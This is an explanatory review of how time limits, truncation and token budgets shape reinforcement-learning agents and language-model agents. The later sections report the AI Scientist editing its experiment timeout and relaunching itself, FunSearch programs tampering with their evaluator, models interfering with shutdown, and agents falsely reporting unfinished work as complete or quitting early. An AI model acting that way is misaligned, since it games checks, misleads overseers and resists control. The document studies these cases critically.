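Suppose an episode has ten steps and no discounting. An agent that jumps on the first step receives 1 and then loses 1 on each of the remaining nine steps, for a return of −8. Each step it waits raises the return by 1. Jumping on the tenth step returns 1 because the episode ends before any penalty. A time-aware agent can learn to stay for nine steps and then jump.

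An agent that sees only the state can't choose to jump only on the last step, because state A looks the same on the first step as on the tenth. It can only jump always, never, or at random. If it jumps with a probability of 10% on each step, it loses about 2.8 per ten-step episode on average. Pardo and colleagues conclude that its best option is to stay put, which is true for episodes of three steps or more. In a two-step episode, an agent that jumps with a probability of 50% on each step gains 0.25 on average, because it sometimes jumps on the last step.

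### Two goals and three steps

A small gridworld shows the effect of all three treatments. Reaching one corner gives a reward of 50, and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move carries a penalty of 1, while staying in place carries none. An episode starts in a random cell and ends after three steps, or earlier if the agent reaches either of these corners. The researchers used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

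| Treatment | Agent's input | Value after the time limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cell | 0 | Heads for the nearest goal, even without time to reach it |
| Time-aware | Cell and time left | 0 | Heads for the nearest goal if it can arrive in time, and otherwise stays put |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | Cell | Estimate for the last cell | Heads for the goal worth 50 |

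The time-aware policy is optimal for an agent with only three steps, and the bootstrapping policy is optimal for one with unlimited time. The standard policy is optimal in neither case.

We can work out why from the values. A cell next to the large goal is worth 49. In any other cell, the standard agent may have one, two or three steps left, so the limit cuts off about one move in three. Pardo and colleagues show that the algorithm then counts the next cell's value only two-thirds of the time:

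V(s) = −1 + ⅔ × γ × V(best neighboring cell)

The agent therefore values cells two, three and four steps from the large goal at about 31, 20 and 12. The last value is wrong, because the agent can't cover four cells in three steps. Trying loses 3, while staying put loses nothing. The error comes from bootstrapping in the middle of an episode, where the next cell's value includes rewards that other episodes reached with more time left. Methods that learn from complete returns avoid this error, though without a clock they still can't solve the Last Moment problem.

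The same values explain why the standard agent undervalues the large goal. Suppose it stands next to the small goal, with the large one seven steps away. Going to the small goal is worth 19. The formula above values the long trip at about 1.4, but with unlimited time it is worth about 40. Partial-episode bootstrapping finds the correct value even though no training episode is long enough to contain the trip. It learns the value of each stretch separately and joins them together.

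### Taking more risk as time runs out

A time-aware agent can also change how much risk it takes. In the Queue of Cars task, the agent drives a car stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from an exit. On each step it can wait, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot, or overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a crash that ends the episode. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

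Suppose the car is one slot from the exit and we ignore discounting. On the last step, the agent should overtake, because overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps left, it should wait first and then overtake if it still needs to. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once and trying again if the car neither moves nor crashes. From two slots away, it should start overtaking earlier, with three steps left. While it has plenty of time left, it should not overtake.

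Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. The time-aware agents learned to adapt to both the distance and the time left. Agents without time information could base their choices only on position, and they learned poor mixtures of waiting and overtaking that varied with the random seed.

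Pardo and colleagues saw similar risk-taking in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with episodes of 300 steps. Hopper receives reward for moving forward, and the episode ends early if it falls. Just before the time limit, the time-aware agent threw itself forward to gain a little extra distance, which they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Similarly, the racing car in Gymnasium's example crosses the finish line while heading for a wall.

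This was the best behavior under the agent's objective, but we can't tell from it whether the agent represented that objective. The network receives the clock reading as an input. If lunging earned more reward at low readings and less at high ones, training would strengthen it only at low readings, whether or not the network calculated that falling would lose no reward.

The team also compared PPO with and without the clock on 19 standard simulated control tasks, using ten random seeds for each. The time-aware version was more stable and scored much better on several tasks. With γ = 0.99, the standard version often did as well at first but then stopped improving, for instance on the robots Walker2d and Humanoid. Pardo and colleagues explain that a better walker falls less often and so reaches the time limit more often, which worsens the conflict in its value estimates.

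### Standing still for the survival bonus

Without discounting, the agent with no clock often failed badly. In Hopper, for example, it learned to stay actively in place, which earned the bonus of 1 per step for not falling.

Standing still was probably not the best policy available, since an agent that hops forward collects the same bonus plus a reward for its speed. The agent more likely stood still because it could not tell how much time remained. With γ = 1, standing still is worth 300 at the start of a 300-step episode and 1 at the end, so the time remaining affects the return far more than the choice of movement does. Pardo and colleagues report that a large discount factor made this agent's training highly unstable.

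*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) found agents that stood still for another reason. The method doesn't use value estimates, so it can't make the bootstrapping mistake. It creates two versions of a policy, one by adding a small random change and the other by subtracting it, runs a whole episode with each, and moves the policy toward the version that scored higher. Each action is a weighted sum of the robot's measurements.

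Four of the standard robots, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, receive a survival bonus on every step until they fall. Humanoid's bonus is 5, so a Humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. Mania and colleagues point out that it would score slightly more than 5,000 by falling forward at the very end, which would be another photo finish.

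Their search kept finding policies that stood still for the full thousand steps. They call these likely local optima, because the bonus discourages the early falls an agent must risk while learning to walk. For example, a Humanoid that lurches forward and falls after 200 steps collects only 1,000 in bonuses. It would have to earn another 4,000 from forward movement in those 200 steps to match one that stands still.

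The researchers removed the survival bonus during training and restored it for testing. Without the bonus, a robot received no reward for standing still but some for moving forward before it fell. The best Humanoid policies trained this way averaged more than 11,500, the highest score published at the time. Removing the bonus was safe here because moving forward was rewarded. In other tasks, it could create a termination bias, an incentive to end the episode early.

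The bonus also makes published scores hard to interpret. Researchers often measured how quickly a method learned by counting the episodes it needed to reach a set score. Two earlier studies set this score at 2,500 and 5,280 for Humanoid. A robot that stands still passes 2,500 after about 500 steps and finishes a full episode only 280 points short of 5,280. Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead, and argued that reaching the lower thresholds is little evidence of locomotion.

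They suggest that the designers included the bonus to help policies that choose actions partly at random. The random actions keep these policies moving, so they are less likely to settle into standing still. Agents trained on the same reward can therefore learn to walk under one learning method and to stand still under another.

### Hopping for two hours

Leaping forward just before the time limit is a failure for a robot that should keep going. Pardo and colleagues therefore trained Hopper and Walker2d again with partial-episode bootstrapping and tested them in episodes of up to a million steps.

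The paper's introduction gives the length of the Hopper agent's training episodes as 200 steps, but its description of the experiment gives 300. The second figure is probably correct, since it appears with the other settings and matches the limit in the photo-finish experiment. With either figure, the test was thousands of times longer than any training episode.

The agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, and Pardo and colleagues published a video of it hopping for more than two hours. At the same number of steps per second, a 300-step training episode lasted just over two seconds. Standard PPO did much worse on both robots, even with training episodes of 1,000 steps.

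With bootstrapping, a hopper gains nothing by lunging just before the time limit, even if it knows exactly when the limit will come. It still receives the estimated value of the pose it ends in, which is low if the robot is about to fall.

In another experiment, the agent steered a ball that pushed a cube to a target. It received a reward of 1 for each target it reached, and a new one appeared elsewhere, so the task had no natural end. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, which was usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one. The standard agent had been trained as if no reward could follow the end of an episode, so it had little reason to leave the ball in a good position for the next target.

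Treating a time-out as a true ending also harms algorithms that use experience replay, which means storing past steps and learning from them repeatedly. The states in which an agent runs out of time depend on its policy, so stored time-outs become misleading as the policy changes. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a larger store of past steps made learning in a gridworld much worse. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, learning was faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

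If the agent has never explored what happens after the time limit, its value estimate there may be wrong, and bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier states. The researchers recommend starting episodes from varied positions so that training covers the states that matter.

### Hidden timers

A time limit looks random to an agent that can't tell the time, because the episode sometimes ends after a step and sometimes doesn't, with no visible difference between the two cases. Pardo and colleagues add that how often a state seems to end the episode depends on the agent's own behavior. If the agent waits in the starting state throughout an episode of T steps, that state seems to end the episode once in every T steps, but if it always leaves at once, the state never seems to end the episode.

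A constant chance of ending has the same effect on the agent's objective as a lower discount factor. Suppose that the episode continues after each step with probability c. The agent receives a reward k steps later only if the episode continues k times in a row, which has a probability of cᵏ. Discounting already multiplies that reward by γᵏ, so its expected worth is

(γc)ᵏ × reward

An agent that faces this risk should therefore behave as if the episode never ends and its discount factor is γc. If γ = 0.99 and an episode lasts 300 steps on average, c is 299/300 and γc is about 0.987. The total discounted value of a reward of 1 per step then falls from 100 to about 75. In the two-goal gridworld, c is two-thirds and γc is 0.66, which made distant goals look nearly worthless.

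Some researchers use this equivalence deliberately. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the discount factor at each safety violation by a number between 0 and 1, which is smaller for larger violations. The simulation continues, but the algorithm values future rewards as though the violation might have ended the episode. As with the emergency stops, this discourages violations only if the rewards ahead are positive.

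If an episode truly ends at random, the agent cannot predict its last step and exploit it. Suppose each step in the Last Moment problem has a 10% chance of being the final one. A jump earns 1 but is followed by an average of nine steps in the trap at −1 each, so its expected value is −8 whenever the agent makes it. Knowing the elapsed time would not help the agent, because the chance of ending is the same at every step. The random draws in the Diplomacy experiments worked similarly.

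When a designer hides a fixed time limit from an agent, any clue to the time restores the advantage of acting differently near the end. Because the limit never varies, knowing the time elapsed is as useful as knowing the time left. Pardo and colleagues mention several possible clues. If a robot always starts from the same place and moves forward at a steady speed, its position roughly indicates how much time has passed. An agent whose network carries a memory from one step to the next can, in principle, count the steps. Designers also often feed the network its last few observations together, which can help if those observations contain something that changes with time.

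Leaving the clock out of the input is thus an unreliable way to prevent photo finishes. Pardo and colleagues prefer to include it in time-limited tasks because this is simpler than relying on memory and makes it easier to see what the policy has learned. But in a task that always starts the same way and has no randomness, an agent with a clock can learn a fixed schedule of actions and ignore everything else it observes.

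Agents that cannot observe how much time remains often still do reasonably well. The limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, or they may seldom encounter the same state at different times. A low discount factor also helps, because the value of a state then depends little on a distant cutoff.

### Time limits in current software

Pardo and colleagues had to remove the time-limit code from OpenAI Gym to test their method. Gymnasium now reports truncations separately from terminations and, according to Towers and colleagues, applies a time limit to its environments by default. But the learning algorithm still has to use the truncation signal correctly.

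Some widely used code has failed to distinguish truncation, when a time limit cuts an episode off, from termination, when the episode reaches a true end state. *Snapshot Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had to correct how the PPO program in CleanRL, a popular collection of learning algorithms, handled truncation, and followed the approach of another library, Stable Baselines3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential detail in implementing such algorithms and warns that confusing the two corrupts the value estimates near every time limit.

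In the earlier example, where every step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, treating the cutoff as a termination ignores a next state worth 100, so the target for the last step is too low by 99. The full return is too low by about 36 a hundred steps earlier, and by less than 1 five hundred steps earlier. The returns are therefore nearly correct for much of a 1,000-step episode but for almost none of a 50-step one.

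Bootstrapping at time limits is now common. The 2026 paper on safety violations describes it as standard for algorithms that learn from stored experience. Zehnder (2026) applies it to five methods of estimating returns in *rl-triton*, a library of fast programs for graphics processors, and explains how programmers can get it wrong. Training data is usually stored as one long list of consecutive episodes, so the state listed after a truncated step is the start of the next episode. Its value is unrelated to the truncated episode, so the programmer has to supply the value of the true final state separately.

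*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) takes a different approach, which is to let episodes run on past the nominal limit. Extra steps reduce the error because discounting makes distant rewards small. If the largest reward per step is r_max, then n extra steps leave an error of at most

r_max × γⁿ/(1 − γ)

With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, about 460 extra steps bring this below 1. The method needs no estimate of the final state's value, but it requires more simulation.

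### Old benchmark results

Mishandled or inconsistent time limits have affected published scores, most visibly on Atari games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* notes that some studies stopped each game after 5 minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, and a 30-minute score is about six times a 5-minute one. Several leading agents also had nearly identical scores on such games because they all reached the limit.

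The researchers then tested Rainbow, a strong Atari agent of the time, against human world records in 58 games. It beat none of the records with a 5-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit, and three with no limit.

They also doubted a score of 2,311,815 that the original PPO paper reported for Atlantis, which they thought impossible to reach in 30 minutes. A later study offers a probable explanation. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five PPO programs on 56 Atari games. The three best performed about equally overall but differed significantly in nine games. One of the three was Baselines, OpenAI's original version, which allowed episodes longer than 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. The other two stopped at exactly that point. When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same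 limit, the differences in three of the nine games disappeared:

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines, longer limit | Baselines, 108,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |

The longer limit raised the score in Atlantis and lowered it in the two sports games, presumably because a losing agent had more time to lose points. These differences came from episode length rather than bootstrapping, and episode length did not explain the results in six of the nine games. It can still change a comparison between algorithms when researchers test each one with a different program. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that had assumed such programs were interchangeable.

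A time limit's length can also change which strategy is best. According to *Atari-5* (2022), a short limit in the shooting game Demon Attack requires an agent to take risks to score quickly, while a long one makes staying alive more important. In that study, Go-Explore had a limit of 400,000 frames (nearly two hours), while most other agents had 30 minutes.

Researchers disagree about whether to limit total game time. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* recommends no such limit, but stops a game after five minutes without any reward, partly because a bug can leave games such as BattleZone running forever. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues for keeping the 30-minute limit because an agent in Kangaroo may otherwise circle endlessly, and because a limit favors agents that score quickly. The five-minute rule would stop the circling only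 if it earned no reward, so an agent that had found a rewarding loop, like the boat in the lagoon, could continue indefinitely.

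## Language-model agents under time and length budgets

A language-model agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web. An episode is one attempt at a task. It can end when the agent submits a final answer or when the program enforces a limit on tokens, turns (a turn is one action by the model and the response to it) or elapsed time. The context window, the most text the model can take in at once, also limits the episode unless the program shortens the text along the way.

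The boat in the lagoon and the hopping robot collected reward throughout an episode, but a language-model agent usually receives reward only once, at the end. For example, in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) train agents that can receive a nonzero reward only at the last step. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) defines the objective as the probability of completing the task within a budget of T steps. Under this objective, an extra step helps only if it raises the chance of success, and it does harm if it uses up a step that the agent needs to submit an answer.

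### When another step is worth taking

Let p be the chance that the answer the agent could submit now is correct, and q the chance that it would be correct after n more steps. Let s be the chance that the agent would still manage to submit it before the limit. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including unfinished work, earns 0. Without discounting, continuing is better when

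s × q > p

A coding agent might have a repair that is 60% likely to work. Testing and revising it would take 20 more steps and raise the chance to 75%. If the agent is 90% likely to finish in time, continuing has an expected return of 0.675, so it should continue. At 70%, the expected return falls to 0.525, so it should submit immediately.

With no limit, s is 1 and the agent should continue whenever q is above p, however small the gain and however many steps it takes. A cost of c per step or a discount factor γ sets a higher bar:

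s × q − cn > p, with a cost per step

γⁿ × s × q > p, with discounting

In the example, a cost of 0.01 per step reduces 0.675 to 0.475, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces it to about 0.55. Either one makes it better to submit at once.

If the agent has nothing worth submitting, p is zero. Quitting can't be better than continuing unless the reward penalizes extra steps, because any chance of success is better than none. The people who pay for the computing time may still prefer that the agent quit. *BAGEN* (2026) tests a rule that stops a run as soon as the model predicts it can't succeed. The rule saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but also had the highest rate of stopping runs that would have succeeded, at 6.6%. *BAGEN* also lists late recognition of failure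 and persistent optimism among the models' errors, so without such a rule an agent will often continue a hopeless run.

Designers can also train a separate model to manage the trade-off between accuracy and brevity. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a small model to read a larger model's reasoning and decide when there is enough of it to choose the next action. The small model takes the discount factor as an input, so users can change the balance without retraining it.

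### Carrying on after the work is done

Some agents keep working when they could stop. *SynthDCB* (2026) tests five leading models on 180 tasks in which an agent controls simulated devices. The researchers stopped each run after a set number of turns, let the simulation play out to its fixed end, and checked which goals the agent's actions had achieved. They compared this with the goals achieved in runs that the agent itself had ended by the same turn. At turn 10, the figure for the stopped runs was higher by 19.0 to 44.8 percentage points, so agents often continued after they had done enough to achieve the goals. The researchers call this conservative stopping.

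A larger budget helped some models much more than others. Raising the cutoff from 20 turns to 50 increased success by 0.13 points for each GPT model, 3.1 for DeepSeek and 14.7 for Gemini.

When only success is rewarded, the surplus turns don't reduce the agent's reward as long as the limit is far away. The agent may be taking them because it is unsure whether it has succeeded and has good reason to check, rather than to prolong the run for reward. The experiment compared finished models, so it can't show whether they learned to continue from their training reward.

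The evidence of a link to reward is better for the growth of answers during reinforcement learning, which Ayoub and colleagues observed even when training rewarded only correctness. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* tested the link by rewarding length directly and varying the discount factor. Its experiments show that reward affects length, but not that a model writes more in order to get reward.

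Agents also run long because they get stuck. Zou and colleagues describe agents that repeat questions or fall into unproductive loops. Unlike the boat's circles, these loops earn no reward, and they attribute them to the agent losing track of the problem.

### The AI Scientist and its timeout

A well-known case of an agent trying to get more time involves the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built in 2024 with researchers at the universities of Oxford and British Columbia. The system uses language models to propose machine-learning ideas, write and run the experiments, and draft a paper on the results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts, quotes the system's developers, two of whom, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, also co-wrote the collection.

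The developers gave each experiment two hours. When one experiment hit this limit, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script repeatedly launch new copies of itself until it crashed. The developers write that the system "occasionally tried sneaky ways to run code for longer". Sakana AI's announcement also presented such edits as something the system did to increase its chance of success.

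The timeout edit fits the stopping condition. An experiment that needs three hours cannot succeed under a two-hour limit, and doubling the limit makes success possible. But the limit applied to the experiment and not to the language model's own episode, so the edit gave the model no extra time to think or write.

Critics have a simpler explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes Jimmy Koppel, who had examined the system closely and points out that Aider, the coding tool inside it, shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. If the error is that the program ran out of time, a longer limit is an obvious fix. Outside readers of the released code also noted that the edited timer seems to have been part of the experiment script, which the system was supposed to rewrite, and that the instructions did not forbid changing it. They could not be certain, because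 the screenshots don't match the released code exactly.

The two explanations predict the same edit in this case. Their predictions would differ if the instructions had said that the limit was a rule, or if extra time could not have helped. The developers describe no such comparison, and nobody tested whether the edit was related to the reward used to train the underlying model. The developers also give only a single example of each edit, from a system that produced hundreds of papers in a week, so we can't tell how often such edits happened.

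In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down before they finished a task. Possible explanations include training that rewards finishing, instructions that don't make clear whether the shutdown takes priority, and a tendency toward self-preservation.

### Timers that limit a run and timers that measure a score

A timer can also be part of the score. Suppose an agent has to write a program and scores higher the faster the program runs. If the agent can alter the clock, it could raise its score by making a ten-second run appear to take one second, without changing how long anything actually takes.

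Tampering with a limit gives the run more time, but the score improves only if the agent or its program does something useful with it. Extending a limit is therefore evidence about how an agent treats an obstacle to its task, while falsifying a measurement is more direct evidence that its behavior tracks the score. The AI Scientist's edit extended a limit, so counting it as an attack on the scoring would overstate what it did.

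FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, provides an example of tampering with a score, though not with a timer. A language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the system gives the best ones back to the model to improve. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs found where the evaluator kept the correct answer in memory and changed it to make the test easier. Others changed their own inputs or returned a type of number that the scoring code did not expect.

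The system keeps the programs that score well, but the score did not change the language model, which was already trained. A program that cheated by accident would survive because it scored well, like the Q*bert networks that evolved to jump off their platforms. The tampering therefore does not require the model to intend it.

### Wrapping up near the end of the context window

Other agents stop sooner than they need to. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes adapting the company's coding agent, Devin, to a new Anthropic model, the first Cognition had seen that took account of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarized its progress and moved more quickly to finish tasks. It took shortcuts or left work incomplete when it seemed to judge that the window was nearly full, even when plenty of room remained. Engineers call this behavior "context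 anxiety", though the name doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. An agent that underestimates its remaining budget also underestimates the stopping condition's s, the chance of finishing in time. It can then submit too early, even though submitting would be right if its estimate were correct.

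Cognition first tried instructions, but a reminder at the start of the conversation was not enough, and the engineers had to add another at the end. They then found that they could enable a version of the model with a million-token window but limit use to 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally, as if it had plenty of room. The "eagerness" setting in Stratego made a similar adjustment in the opposite direction, so that a draw looked closer than it was. In both cases the engineers left the policy unchanged and altered what it observed about the limit.

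This comparison is good evidence that the apparent budget influenced the behavior, although Cognition gives no figures for it. It is weaker evidence about training. The model ran more commands in parallel early in its context window and became more cautious later, which Cognition takes to suggest that Anthropic trained it to be aware of how many tokens its actions would produce. This is a guess by a customer that did not see the training, and Cognition did not test whether reward had produced the early finishes.

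*Lost in Context*, a later study by Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), is the first to examine context anxiety systematically. It finds that leading models sometimes fail at problems they can solve, partly because they can't accurately estimate how many tokens a task will need. This is a different mistake from misjudging how many tokens are left, but it has the same effect on s. The study also shows that models can learn other strategies for long problems that avoid the behavior. This makes the behavior less likely to be a fixed limit on what the models can do, but it doesn't identify the cause.

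Models may also use less context without ending the task. Many agents can "compact" their context by replacing earlier text with a shorter summary. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) records how full the budget is when a model first does this. When told to consider compacting only at 85%, most models wait until close to that point. Without this instruction, Anthropic's Claude Opus first compacted at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget, or after roughly 20,000 tokens. Models from Kimi and DeepSeek also compacted much earlier.

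The researchers suggest that K3 may save tokens even when it has room because Kimi's developers trained it with a penalty for overly long runs. This is plausible, since a penalty for each step lowers the value of continuing, but the researchers did not test it by training a model with and without the penalty. The instruction's effect also shows that a direct request easily changes this habit. Keeping less text has advantages. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, an agent that decided for itself when to compact its context processed 41% fewer input tokens in total on one set of office tasks. The researchers warn that keeping less text can have drawbacks too.

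### Quitting with the work unfinished

Tests with long tasks provide the clearest numbers on early stopping. *SkillHorizon* (2026) uses tasks of increasing length, up to about a million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 195 of 1,050 tasks. Of its 855 failures, 746 ended because the model submitted a final answer, not because it ran out of budget. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 78.6% of the shortest tasks but only 8.1% of the longest. When it submitted an unsuccessful final answer, it had typically left 96.1% of its budget unused on the longest tasks, compared with 18.1% on the shortest.

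In one of the longest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after completing 11 of 81 required pages. It had used 172 of the 1,715 tool attempts it was allowed. At that rate, all 81 pages would have taken about 1,270 attempts, well within the limit. If the score depends on all 81 pages, the agent had almost nothing to gain by submitting 11, and any reasonable chance of finishing would have been worth pursuing. The model had not yet compacted its context, so lost text can't explain why it stopped either.

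*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, has a similar result. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called the "finish" command before completing the required work, though in nearly all of these it had done some of it. Only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. The proportions varied by model. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. The researchers expect a larger budget to help the models that reach the limit but not the ones that stop early.

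These agents often reported that the case was complete when it wasn't. Readers who didn't know the model or its grade judged what each final summary claimed, but the first two readers agreed only moderately, and others settled their disagreements. The false reports suggest that agents may stop too early because they overestimate p, the chance that their present work is already enough. An agent could do this while trying to succeed, without any preference for short episodes. The researchers add that agents fail to finish mainly because they don't find the route to the goal. However, a summary that claims success is weak evidence of what the model estimated, since the model could also have learned to write such summaries because they earned reward in training.

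The program that runs the agent also affects outcomes. *SkillHorizon* reports substantially different results when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. An explanation based only on what the model learned from reward would also have to account for this difference.

In *Compiled Agency* (2026), language models wrote programs to play games, including StarCraft II, and chose when to stop improving them. When a session's results never leveled off, the model stopped after an amount of text characteristic of that model, which the researchers call its "effective transcript budget". They add that this budget describes when models stop and does not identify a mechanism inside them.

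For seven of ten models, a combined rule predicted stopping more accurately than this budget alone. Under this rule, a session ends when the agent reaches the budget or, if sooner, when its results have leveled off and it has spent some time wrapping up. No other visible sign of progress improved the predictions. In seven of the nine models other than OpenAI's Astra, the last test before stopping was usually a repeat of an earlier test on an unchanged program. Astra solved the task quickly, confirmed the result and stopped.

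If an agent compared p with s × q at every step, its stopping time should depend mostly on how much the next hour of work would improve the result. Each model's typical run length looks more like a habit, perhaps learned from the lengths of runs that earned reward in training. None of these tests varied the training reward, so this explanation is also a supposition.

### How training scores an unfinished answer

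Limits affect training as well as testing. When a model reaches the cap before it submits an answer, its trainers have to decide how to score the run. They can give it zero, leave it out of the training data, or credit it with an estimate of what it would have earned if it had continued, and the model learns something different in each case.

Suppose a model can answer a type of question briefly or at length. Brief answers always finish and are right 60% of the time. Half of the long answers finish before the cap, and 80% of those are right. The other half reach the cap, and 30% of them would have been right if the model had finished.

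| Treatment of answers cut off at the cap | Average for brief answers | Average for long answers | What training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0.60 | 0.40 | Brief answers |
| Exclusion from training | 0.60 | 0.80 | Long answers |
| Estimated value of continuing | 0.60 | 0.55 | Brief answers, by a small margin |

Giving unfinished answers a reward of zero treats the cap as a termination. This is the right objective if the same cap will apply when people use the model, because an unfinished answer will then be worthless. But it trains the model to be brief even where longer work would be better without a cap. Suppose half of the long answers hit the cap, and 80% of each half would be right if allowed to finish. Long answers would then earn an average reward of 0.80 without a cap, but they earn only 0.40 in training.

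Excluding episodes that exceed the cap from training removes the penalty for running over. It also removes failures, so long answers look better than they are. In this example they score 0.80, although they would be right only 55% of the time without the cap and 40% of the time with it. Training then favors long answers, even though they are the worse option with or without the cap. A model that always ran over would provide no training data.

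When a run hits the cap, training can use an estimate of how the run would have turned out. Pardo and colleagues recommended this method, called bootstrapping, for tasks with no natural time limit. It is correct here if the cap exists only to save computing time during training. It requires a good estimate, which is difficult to make for language models because the reward comes so late.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) proposes a way to make these estimates for coding agents. The method stops training runs early, so training does not have to wait for long runs to end. It scores each partial run against written criteria that another model has summarized, then compares the partial runs to decide which behavior to strengthen. The score is a prediction of the reward at the end of the whole run, not a reward for each good step. An error in the prediction would therefore become an error in the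 training signal, and a model could learn to make its early work look promising.

### Cutting runs short on purpose

Zou and colleagues cut runs short in order to improve training. They worked with language models that solve puzzles by asking questions, such as guessing a hidden number or identifying hidden logic circuits. The algorithms they used strengthen actions with a positive advantage, which is a measure of how much better things went after an action than the value estimate predicted. For an action at step t, one common estimate of the advantage is

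A(t) = δ(t) + γλ × δ(t + 1) + (γλ)² × δ(t + 2) + …

where each δ is the reward at a step plus the change in the value estimate, with the next estimate discounted by γ, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

Once an agent loses track of the puzzle, its value estimate tends to drift downward with every turn. All of these small losses count against the actions that came before. Zou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the expected advantage of a useful early question turns negative if the stall lasts long enough. When γλ is close to 1, this happens when

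κ × ρ > Δ/L

where Δ is the number of steps between the question and the start of the stall and L is the length of the stall. The agent's belief in the correct answer falls by at least ρ at each stalled step, and κ is a lower bound on how strongly the value estimate responds. If κ × ρ is 0.25, for instance, a question asked two steps before the stall loses its credit once the stall lasts more than eight steps.

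A generous turn limit can make training worse. When the researchers raised the limit from 6 turns to 15, early actions in failed episodes received less credit. Their method ends a training episode when the agent appears to be stuck. In the circuit task, for example, it stops after three turns in a row fail to rule out any candidate. With this change, success on the circuit task rose from 61.7% to 77.8% for one learning algorithm. Training episodes across the tasks used up to 34% fewer tokens.

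Cutting at the wrong time has the opposite effect. To measure this, the researchers took successful runs from a trained model and cut some of them at turn 3 of a possible 10. The more runs they cut, the less credit the early actions received, even though those actions had led to success, because the cut removed the later steps and the final reward. The experiment involved no further training, so it measures the error in the training signal, not what a model would learn from it.

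The researchers did train models in a separate comparison, where they cut runs at random by giving each step a fixed chance of being the last. The table gives the models' scores on the circuit task and on a task in which the model infers a person's taste in films.

| Rule for ending training runs early | Circuit task | Film preference task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.67 | 42.00 |
| Random, 10% chance per step | 69.00 | not tested |
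| Random, 20% | 57.50 | 43.33 |
| Random, 50% | 13.17 | 44.67 |
| Random, 80% | not tested | 39.00 |
| When the agent appears to be stuck | 77.83 | 49.00 |

If a run that ends early earns nothing, cutting runs at random lowers the effective discount factor, as hidden timers do in control tasks. With a 10% chance of ending at each step, a reward five steps away keeps about 59% of its value. With a 50% chance, it keeps about 3%, so the model can learn little from questions that lead to reward only later. This fits the collapse on the circuit task. Performance on the film preference task held up much better under heavy cutting, though the differences of a few points are too small to support much of a conclusion. Zou and colleagues suggest that heavy cutting suits tasks with unlimited possible answers, where agents get stuck early and often, while moderate cutting suits tasks with a short list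 of candidates, such as the circuit puzzle.

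## Training agents to be indifferent to how long they run

Time limits, penalties per step and early cut-offs all change how much an agent gains by running longer. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, instead proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they run. He wants to prevent future AI agents from resisting shutdown. An agent can usually achieve more of whatever it pursues by staying on, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down, just as the CoastRunners boat had a reason not to finish its race.

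In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) turned the proposal into a training method and tested it on simple agents. In the latest version, from May 2026, they also explain why they expect the method to work on more capable agents.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

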